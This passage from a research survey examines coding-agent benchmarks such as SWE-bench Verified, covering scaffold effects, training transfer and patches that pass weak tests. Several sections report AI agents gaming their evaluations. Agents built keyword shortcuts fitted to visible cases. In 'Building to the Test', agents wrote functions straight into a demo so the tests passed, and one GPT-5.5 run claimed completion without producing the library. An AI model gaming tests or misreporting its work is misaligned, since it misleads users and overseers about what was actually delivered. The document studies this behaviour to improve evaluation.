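Controlled comparisons mostly find smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved the success rate of two recent models by at most eight points, although it changed the number of tokens the agents used by a factor of 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested several models on 58 sequences of coding requests, first with mini-SWE-agent and then with other scaffolds. None of the twelve pairings of a model with another scaffold did better than mini-SWE-agent, and in seven of them the difference could have been due to chance.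 But GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29.3 points when it ran in Codex. This model broke existing behaviour more often in every other scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent, so a large scaffold effect may reflect a peculiarity of one model.

A model's context length, the most text it can take in at once, can affect its score as much as the scaffold does. In results collected by Shen and colleagues, Devstral Small 2 scored 50% on Verified with a context length of about 32,000 tokens, 59% with 64,000 and 68% with 256,000. Anyone who compared the first score with another model's score at 256,000 tokens would mistake a difference in context length for a difference in ability.

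Changes to how evaluators run a benchmark can also raise scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. When it re-tested important models, their performance improved significantly. The models had not changed, so a chart that mixed scores from before and after the upgrade would show progress the models had not made. Epoch AI's default chart leaves out the older scores.

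This resembles the suspicion that repair researchers had debugged their tools for Defects4J. In both cases, engineering work around the central method raises the score, and only some of that work helps elsewhere. Giving an agent a larger context window should help with any large codebase, but teaching it how Django runs its tests will help only with Django. A leaderboard score combines both kinds of improvement, and separating them requires testing the agent on other tasks.

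### Tuning a scaffold on visible tasks

Some researchers now use AI systems to improve scaffolds automatically, but the resulting scaffolds can easily overfit the tasks used for tuning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines methods that repeatedly revise a scaffold and keep the revisions that work best. These methods had produced clear gains on the tasks they were tuned on. When the researchers tuned scaffolds on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and tested them on others, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% in one comparison, stayed at 72.1% in another and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% in the third. They concluded that the revisions had added shortcuts for particular tasks instead of improving the scaffolds' design.

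Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents. In five of its 25 assignments, the coding agent receives a working agent and has to raise its score on an existing benchmark, such as Terminal-Bench or OSWorld, which tests computer use. The coding agent can rewrite the other agent's prompts and code but can't change the underlying model. It sees results on some of the existing benchmark's cases, and the researchers hold back others for the final test.

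Five coding agents attempted each assignment, for 25 runs in all. The agents they produced gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 points on the held-back ones. Only 13 of the 25 beat the original agent on the held-back cases. Both sets of cases came from the same pool, so a harder or less familiar benchmark can't explain the difference.

The clearest example of a gain that did not carry over comes from PinchBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords in each request and then followed prepared instructions for the task types it had seen. The agent raised the score by 59.4 points on the visible cases but lowered it by 15.1 on the held-back ones. Wang and colleagues found solutions fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

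Luck probably explains part of the remaining difference. The researchers kept whichever version of an agent scored highest on the visible cases, of which each assignment had only about 22. When several versions are equally good, the one with the highest score on so few cases has usually had some luck, which it won't have again on new cases.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a team that improves a scaffold for it should gain less from fitting individual tasks than it would on a smaller benchmark. But such a team usually tunes its scaffold and reports its score on the same tasks, and no one has measured how much of the typical gain would carry over to other tasks.

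### Training for SWE-bench and other kinds of coding

Developers can also improve an agent by training its model. A common method is to have a strong agent attempt many tasks that resemble SWE-bench's, record its steps, and train a smaller model to imitate the successful attempts. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, used 491 such records to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, inserted bugs into 128 Python projects, none among SWE-bench's twelve, and trained a model of the same size on about 5,000 recorded attempts. It reached 40.2% on Verified.

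Few studies of this kind measure whether the gain carries over to other benchmarks. Pan and colleagues also tested their model on SWE-bench Lite, where its score rose from 3.0% to 15.3%, but Lite and Verified are both subsets of SWE-bench and share 93 tasks. Shen and colleagues tested only on Verified. Large AI companies report many scores with a new model, but the model differs from the previous one in many ways at once, so the scores don't show whether the gain from any one change carries over.

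The most direct test comes from Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They compared seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench-style work with the models those groups had started from. Because nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, they built three sets of tasks from Django's code: writing a method from its description, completing a half-written method, and finding and repairing a broken method in a file, given the error output. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench's programming-contest problems.

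The table shows how many points each model gained or lost through its training. DeepSWE-Preview is a model and is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing a method | Completing a method | Repairing a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | -11.4 | -33.4 | -2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | -2.5 | -5.6 | -0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | -5.0 | -7.2 | -2.9 |
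| R2E-Gym 32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | -2.0 | -6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2E-Gym 7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | -9.8 | -2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | -47.1 | -48.8 | -16.2 | -8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | -0.9 |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on Verified. Of their 28 results on the other tasks, 18 were declines and 10 were gains of at most five points. Many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, since each set of Django tasks has 359 items and each model tried them once. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM sometimes failed to follow the instructions for how to answer, which accounts for some of the largest declines.

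Another limitation of the comparison is that the models answered the Django and LiveCodeBench questions directly, without a scaffold. Much of what they learned in training may have been how to work inside one. Pan and colleagues found that before training, their largest model got stuck repeating the same action in 29% of its attempts on Verified. A model that stops doing this will solve more issues, but a test that asks for a single answer can't measure that improvement. The results show that a gain of 30 points on Verified can leave a model no better at repairing a single method in Django, but they don't prove that the training was useless outside SWE-bench.

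Training on one task usually did not improve performance on others, even without scaffolds. Shibaev and colleagues trained two models separately on each of the three Django tasks. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, only 5 of the 18 results were gains.

### Training for SWE-bench and other issue-fixing benchmarks

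Gains carry over better when the other benchmark also asks an agent to resolve issues in a repository. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on attempts at 230 of Verified's 500 issues. The model first imitated recorded attempts, with more weight on those that were correct and efficient and that explored different parts of the code. In the second stage, it wrote patches and tests, and was rewarded for correct patches and for tests that exposed wrong ones. The researchers tested it on the remaining 270 issues and on three other benchmarks.

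Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model using only rewards. The model attempted 512 tasks from SWE-Gym and learned from which of its patches passed the tests. They compared four versions of the training. The first used the original tasks. The second replaced the tasks that the model never solved at the start with easier ones. For the third, they audited the tasks and repaired or removed those whose tests rejected correct fixes. The fourth added tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches that would otherwise pass. They repeated each version three times and tested the resulting models on 397 Verified tasks and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

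| Study | Training tasks | Held-out Verified tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | 230 Verified issues | 31.9% → 43.0% | SWE-PolyBench 20.4% → 31.8%<br>SWE-Bench Pro 2.3% → 20.2%<br>DeepSWE 0% → 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, original | 57.2% → 60.2% | SWE-Bench Pro V2 53.8% → 53.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, never-solved tasks replaced | 57.2% → 61.3% | SWE-Bench Pro V2 53.8% → 51.4% |
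| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, audited | 57.2% → 62.6% | SWE-Bench Pro V2 53.8% → 56.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Gym, audited, with extra tests | 57.2% → 62.6% | SWE-Bench Pro V2 53.8% → 57.3% |

In the study by Mohsin and colleagues, the model gained about as much on SWE-PolyBench, which covers several programming languages, as on Verified. On Verified, it gained 11.1 points both on issues from projects that appeared in its training and on issues from other projects. If it had mainly learned the details of particular projects, it should have gained more on the projects it had trained on. However, the researchers had analysed all 500 Verified issues while developing their method, so the issues from other projects were not a completely independent test.

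The jump on SWE-Bench Pro may be the least informative evidence of transfer, even though it looks like the best. Either stage of training on its own raised the score from 2.3% to nearly 16%. Since two quite different kinds of training had the same large effect, the original model probably had a basic problem that both fixed. About 39% of its attempts on Pro ran into formatting errors or ran out of room for text, compared with 20% on Verified. The first stage of training reduced the Pro figure to 26%.

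DeepSWE's tasks were too hard for a model of this size, so the unchanged score of zero is weak evidence about transfer. The model showed a slight sign of improvement after the first stage, passing at least one of the required new tests on 21 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, up from 17.

The results from Zhang and colleagues are less encouraging. Training on the original SWE-Gym tasks raised the score on Verified by three points but didn't raise the score on Pro, and replacing the never-solved tasks apparently lowered the Pro score slightly. Only the audited tasks produced gains on both benchmarks, and adding extra tests to them made no clear difference. The gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same training, which was one to four points. On each benchmark, the weakest run with audited tasks and no extra tests did no better than the best run with original tasks.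 Averaged across the two benchmarks, however, every one of these audited runs gained more than every run with original tasks.

The faults in the original tasks suggest why a gain might not carry over. In 142 of the 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes. One pandas test, like the test in SWE-bench's scikit-learn task, required a warning in the developer's exact words, which the issue did not give. In one set of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the developer's sentence earned a reward. Training on such tasks rewards a model for guessing or remembering a developer's choices. This could help on Verified, where some tests have the same fault, but not on the corrected version of Pro. Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also chose which version of each model to keep by its score on 100 other Verified tasks, which may have favoured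 performance on Verified too.

Two further studies tested other languages. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a model trained first to imitate 300,000 attempts recorded without running any code, and then on attempts in which the agent could run code. A model that skipped the first stage scored 55.7% on Verified and 30.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The researchers report that adding the first stage greatly improved the Multilingual score, although most of the training was in Python. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reports results on Verified, Multilingual and Pro. It uses two scaffolds for Verified and Multilingual but only one for Pro, because the second never worked properly with that benchmark. This difficulty suggests one reason many researchers stop at one benchmark.

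These studies are consistent with the limited evidence from program repair, where RewardRepair's extra training stage also improved results on all four sets of bugs. However, the studies all used fairly small models. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with a leading commercial model. A developer would have to train two versions of the model that differ in one respect and test both on several benchmarks.

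### Training with one scaffold and working in another

A trained model may also depend on the scaffold in which its training examples were recorded. Most public examples come from one scaffold, OpenHands. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four trained models and the two base models they were built from on Verified in several scaffolds. The trained models' scores fell sharply in some of the other scaffolds. For example, Nebius-SWE-Rebench scored 49.7% with OpenHands and 20.4% with mini-SWE-agent.

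The researchers attribute the differences to training, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But the original models also had lower scores, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped from 29.0% with OpenHands to 8.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a larger proportional loss than Nebius-SWE-Rebench's. Comparing each trained model with its original in the same scaffold better shows whether the benefit of training carries over. The table gives these differences in points.

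| Trained model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | +23.6 | +21.0 | -10.0 | +29.6 |
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

By this measure, nearly all of the gains carried over at least partly. The single loss occurred because SWE-Lego writes its commands in a format that OpenCode can't read, so the agent did nothing in most of its attempts there. Repair tools that crashed outside Defects4J lost points in much the same way. The first column is less reliable than the others because the models' own developers reported most of its scores, and SERA's developers recorded their training examples with another scaffold, SWE-agent.

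Thangarajah and colleagues thought models were learning one scaffold's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They therefore trained another Qwen model on 576 successful attempts, collected in Claude Code, in which the agent wrote a plan and then followed it. They tested the model with and without asking it to write a plan first.

| Scaffold | Before and after training, no plan | Before and after training, with a plan |
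|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

The model improved in all three scaffolds, but by far the most in the one it was trained with. The researchers conclude that it learned a general planning skill rather than the habits of one scaffold, but the results suggest that it learned some of both. Without a plan, the gain was 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The OpenCode gain amounts to eight tasks and could easily be chance.

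### Training for one project

Training can also target a single project. Shen and colleagues had a strong model make changes to Django, starting from randomly chosen functions, and trained a smaller model on 8,000 records of this work. The records contained nothing about the issues in SWE-bench Verified or their fixes. The smaller model then resolved 52.2% of Verified's Django issues, about the same as the strong model's 51.2%. The smaller model could not reach that level when trained on general data from other projects, even with twice as many records.

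This helps companies with large codebases of their own, because they could train a cheap model to work well on that code. It also means that a developer could improve a model's results on nearly half of SWE-bench Verified by training it on Django, without ever showing it a benchmark task. Yang and colleagues found that they could specialize models in particular projects with only a minor loss on others. But the higher score would overstate how much the model had improved on code it had not been trained on.

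## Whether the patches that agent benchmarks accept are correct

Hidden tests are harder to fit than the visible tests that repair tools used, but wrong patches can still pass them. Several groups have therefore re-examined patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, as Qi and colleagues did with GenProg's patches.

### Adding tests to SWE-bench Verified

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write extra tests. It runs each one on two versions of the program, one with the developer's fix and one with the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

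One task is to make the plotting library seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. A patch from an IBM agent removes the missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length. It passes the original test but fails when only x has a missing value.

The researchers found 26 tasks in Verified with weak tests. Agents had passed those tasks with 584 patches, of which 92 (16%) were wrong. The program that reads test results from the log also misread results that ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 79 wrong patches, 77 of them new, for a total of 169. The corrections lowered the top score from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied the leader with the second-place agent, and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 leaderboard entries.

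In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked all 877 accepted patches from three agents. They first ran each project's whole test suite, not just the test files that SWE-bench uses. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something else. They then gave a language model the agent's patch and the developer's, and asked for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The model found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%).

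A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issues didn't specify what the program should do where the two patches differed. They estimated from these results that 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six points. That estimate counts the undecided patches as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

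Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something unrelated. In one task, sympy fails to create a point with ordinary coordinates when automatic evaluation is off, and gives an error saying the coordinates are imaginary. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation is off, so sympy accepts imaginary coordinates. GenProg's patches often removed a safeguard in much the same way.

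In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively. Their system writes tests for code that is related to the fix but that no existing test runs. A language model then writes deliberately wrong fixes that still pass the tests, and the system adds tests to catch them. The system also tries correct variants of the developer's fix and loosens any new test that rejects one.

The researchers ran these tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top thirty leaderboard entries at the end of 2025, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. In one Django task, for example, a patch must put the database password into an environment variable, which can only hold text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they fail when the password is a number.

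| Study | Patches checked | Share found wrong | Effect on scores | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, Yu and colleagues | 45 leaderboard entries, December 2024 | 16% on the 26 tasks with weak tests | Top score falls 1.4 points | 11 of 45 entries change rank |
| Solved issues, Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | About 11% (estimate) | About 6 points lower on average | Unchanged after running all the developers' tests |
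| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from the top thirty entries | 19.8% | 14.6 points lower on average | Leader falls to fifth; Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the old order |

All three studies examined the same benchmark, so their results differ largely because of how thoroughly they checked the patches. SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's extra tests on the 11,041 patches, which rejected only 105 of them.

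The SWE-ABS figure may be too high, because new tests can require details that only the developer's fix has. In a pytest task, the developer happened to shorten displayed values to 42 characters, and a generated test required output no longer than that. The researchers found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. If they had left those tasks out instead, the rejected share would have been 15.2%. About a tenth of the tasks therefore account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. Tests based on the developer's fix may also impose the developer's answers to questions that the issue left open. Wang, Pradel and Liu declined to settle such questions for two thirds of the patches they examined by hand.

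Probably between 10% and 20% of accepted patches are wrong, depending mostly on how one treats behaviour that the issue never mentions. The problem extends beyond Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, where the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks. A benchmark with harder tasks therefore does not necessarily have better tests.

### Tests that reject correct patches

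Tests can also fail a correct patch. OpenAI's audit found this fault in many of the Verified tasks that its models failed, and researchers have since automated such audits. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It read each task's instructions, tests and setup, and reported any faults with evidence. It reported faults serious enough to make the task unsolvable in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

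For some benchmarks, the model also read records of agents attempting the tasks. The researchers checked 25 of the serious faults it reported in SWE-bench Verified after reading such records, and fully confirmed 23. They also checked a sample of 56 serious faults it reported in twelve benchmarks without the records, and fully confirmed 73%. The model also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples, although it had no access to OpenAI's audit.

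Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on Verified by 9.9% and changed the models' ranking. This figure doesn't show how many correct patches the tests had rejected, because some of the flagged tasks have other faults, such as tests that are too lenient, and removing any set of tasks that agents usually fail will raise the average. An auditor that has seen agents fail might also be quicker to blame the task, but the researchers tested for this and found that agents' failures did not account for the extra findings.

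These audits are cheap enough to do routinely. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15.

METR found less evidence of wrongly rejected patches. It asked project maintainers to review 31 patches, from 27 issues, that had failed Verified's tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. But with so few issues, the true rate could be nearly 20%. Maintainers also turn down patches for reasons such as poor style, so they might reject a patch that the tests had wrongly failed.

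### When the errors change the order of agents

Wrongly accepted patches raise an agent's score and wrongly rejected ones lower it. If each agent submits one patch per task, its score is:

```
score = correct × (1 - wrongly rejected) + wrong × wrongly accepted
```

Here "correct" is the share of the agent's patches that are correct, and "wrong" is the share that are wrong. "Wrongly rejected" is the share of correct patches that fail the tests, and "wrongly accepted" is the share of wrong patches that pass.

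The invented results below are for 100 tasks. In the first two rows, the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 40% of wrong ones. Each of the other rows changes one of those rates for one agent.

| | Correct patches | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| Agent B | 60 | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| Agent B, if 60% of its wrong patches pass | 60 | 6 | 24 | 78 |
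| Agent A, if 20% of its correct patches fail | 70 | 14 | 12 | 68 |

In the first two rows, both scores are too high, but A still leads. Errors that affect all agents at the same rates can't reverse the order as long as correct patches are more likely to pass than wrong ones. Here they halve A's lead from ten points to five, so the order is more likely to be reversed by chance.

The ranking changes when the errors affect one agent more than the other. The tests might accept more of B's wrong patches, perhaps because B checks its patches against its own tests. B then scores 78 and overtakes A. Or the tests might reject more of A's correct patches, perhaps because B has memorized the exact wording that a test requires and A has not. A then scores 68 and falls behind B.

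In the SWE-ABS results, the ranking changed little among models that used the same scaffold and much more among leaderboard entries that mostly used different ones. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models with mini-SWE-agent, and none moved more than three places. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.99 for all 29 models and 0.98 for the top twenty, whose original scores range from 54% to 74%. For the top thirty leaderboard entries, the correlation is 0.82. OpenHands with GPT-5 rose from 20th to 11th, while one TRAE entry fell from 7th to 18th.

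The different scaffolds are probably not the main reason. The stronger tests lowered the scores of the top thirty entries by 10.6 to 18.4 points and those of the top twenty mini-SWE-agent models by 12.8 to 19.0, a range almost as wide. But the top thirty entries were originally within 8.4 points of each other, so similar differences in losses changed their ranks much more. Many neighbouring entries were also already too close to rank reliably.

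The number of entries that change rank can be misleading for the same reason. UTBoost's extra tests changed the ranks of 24 of the top 30 entries, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

### Agents that can see the tests

Outside a benchmark, agents can usually run a project's existing tests, and many write new ones to check their own work. They can then overfit those tests much as repair tools did. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 449 tasks from Verified. For each task, a language model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue.

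With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the patches passed the model's own test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's tests. In the other 220 tasks, the researchers showed the model its patch, its test and the test results, and let it revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more patches that passed the model's own test, but 14 of them failed the benchmark's tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

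One of these tasks concerns a Django page that displays stored JSON data in Python's format instead of JSON's. The test Claude generated checked only one simple value. The revised patch handled that value, but it displayed a blank placeholder for data that can't be converted to JSON. The benchmark's test requires the data itself to be displayed.

The revisions also produced a net gain of only five tasks. Eight of the 22 revised patches passed the benchmark's tests, but one of those tasks had already been solved, and the revisions broke two other patches that had been correct. Telling the model only whether its test had passed, without showing it the test, did not solve the problem, as 13 of the 18 revised patches still failed the benchmark's tests.

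The failure rate was much lower when the researchers let the model see the benchmark's own tests for the issue. Of the 223 patches that passed those tests, only 13 (5.8%) failed the tests of existing behaviour. But this measure can detect only damage to existing behaviour. It would miss a patch that worked only for the inputs in the tests the model had seen, because there were no hidden tests of the new behaviour.

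Newer agents can pass every test and still not deliver what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in another web framework. A library does nothing until a program uses it, so the researchers' 222 tests of the table's behavior ran on a small demo application.

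In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones passed, but could not read the test code. In eleven of these runs, the library passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four functions, such as sorting and resizing. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent had written at least one of these functions directly into the demo, and the library's version was either missing or unused. To confirm this, they disabled the library's resizing code in one GPT-5.5 run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run that used its library properly, 12 of the 29 tests failed. Another GPT-5.5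 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent reported that it had completed the task.

This differs from patch overfitting because the table behaved correctly in the demo, but the user had asked for a library that other programs could use. Adding tests of the demo would not have exposed the problem. Claude avoided the fault in all three runs where the prompt described the tests as an aid rather than the goal, but produced it in two of the three runs with a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 produced the fault in five of its six runs. The study covers one task and one scaffold, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is.

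### Patches that maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published the study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed Verified's tests. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

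Maintainers are inconsistent in their reviews, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

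The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. Only the first two reasons mean that a patch is wrong, so METR's figure of about half is not comparable with the 11% and 20% above. But the objections went beyond finishing touches, since the results were much the same when METR counted a patch as successful if it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

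GPT-5 produced about as many patches that passed the tests as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but its code quality was substantially worse. Models with nearly equal test scores can therefore differ in how useful their patches are to a maintainer.

METR also found that merge rates rose about ten points per year more slowly than test scores, which would mean that some of the gains on Verified were not gains in mergeable code. But this result is weak. The difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release, and on scikit-learn alone, merge rates seemed to rise faster than test scores.

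METR notes other limits. The study used one benchmark and one scaffold, the issues were old, and the maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally rely on. Newer models might also do better.

FrontierCode is meant to include maintainers' judgment in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Cognition developed for the first version. For each task, maintainers mark some of the criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

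The grading combines several kinds of checks:

- **Hidden tests** check whether the patch works. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, so that they don't reject a good solution for superficial reasons.
- **The agent's own tests** must fail on the original code. A test that passes before the fix doesn't check the fix.
- **Limits on scope** restrict which files the patch may change and how large it may be.
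- **Commands** check that the project still builds and follows its style rules.
- **A language model** reviews qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

One task asks for a function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The patch behaved correctly, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

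Other maintainers might have accepted the patch. METR's reviewers would have rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a benchmark that depends on one maintainer's criteria will probably include some personal preferences. Cognition reports that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but the figure is hard for outsiders to check because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

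Grading for quality may also change which model leads. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but Opus led on the first version of FrontierCode, both on the 100 hardest tasks and on the full set of 150. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than Anthropic's models, though the change in leader could also come from differences in the benchmarks' tasks.

### Comparison with the older repair tools

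Patch overfitting also occurs in coding agents, but apparently at a much lower rate than in early repair tools. Martinez and colleagues judged 73% of the patches that early Java repair tools produced on Defects4J to be incorrect. If 11% to 20% of agents' accepted patches are wrong, those patches are far more reliable. Even if every undecided patch were wrong, only about 31% of the patches from the three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied would be incorrect.

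The figures are not directly comparable, though. Wang, Pradel and Liu warn that conclusions about repair tools may not apply to SWE-bench, because agents there can't see the grading tests.

The researchers also looked for errors in different ways. Martinez and colleagues compared every patch with the developer's fix by hand, while the studies of agents mostly relied on finding a test that exposed a difference. In Zemín and colleagues' study of student programs, held-back tests missed many wrong patches that a check against a formal specification caught, so the rates of wrong patches reported for agents could be too low. Memorization may also lower these rates, because an agent that recalls the developer's fix submits a correct patch but might do worse on an issue it has never seen.

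In the part of Ahmed and colleagues' study most similar to the repair experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches until they passed a visible test. Of the 22 revised patches, 64% failed the hidden tests, not far below the 75% for the repair tool Angelix on student programs. The sample is small, and it includes only tasks where the model's first patch had failed its own test, so the tasks were probably harder than average. But the result suggests that agents' lower error rates depend partly on not being able to keep revising a patch until it passes the tests.
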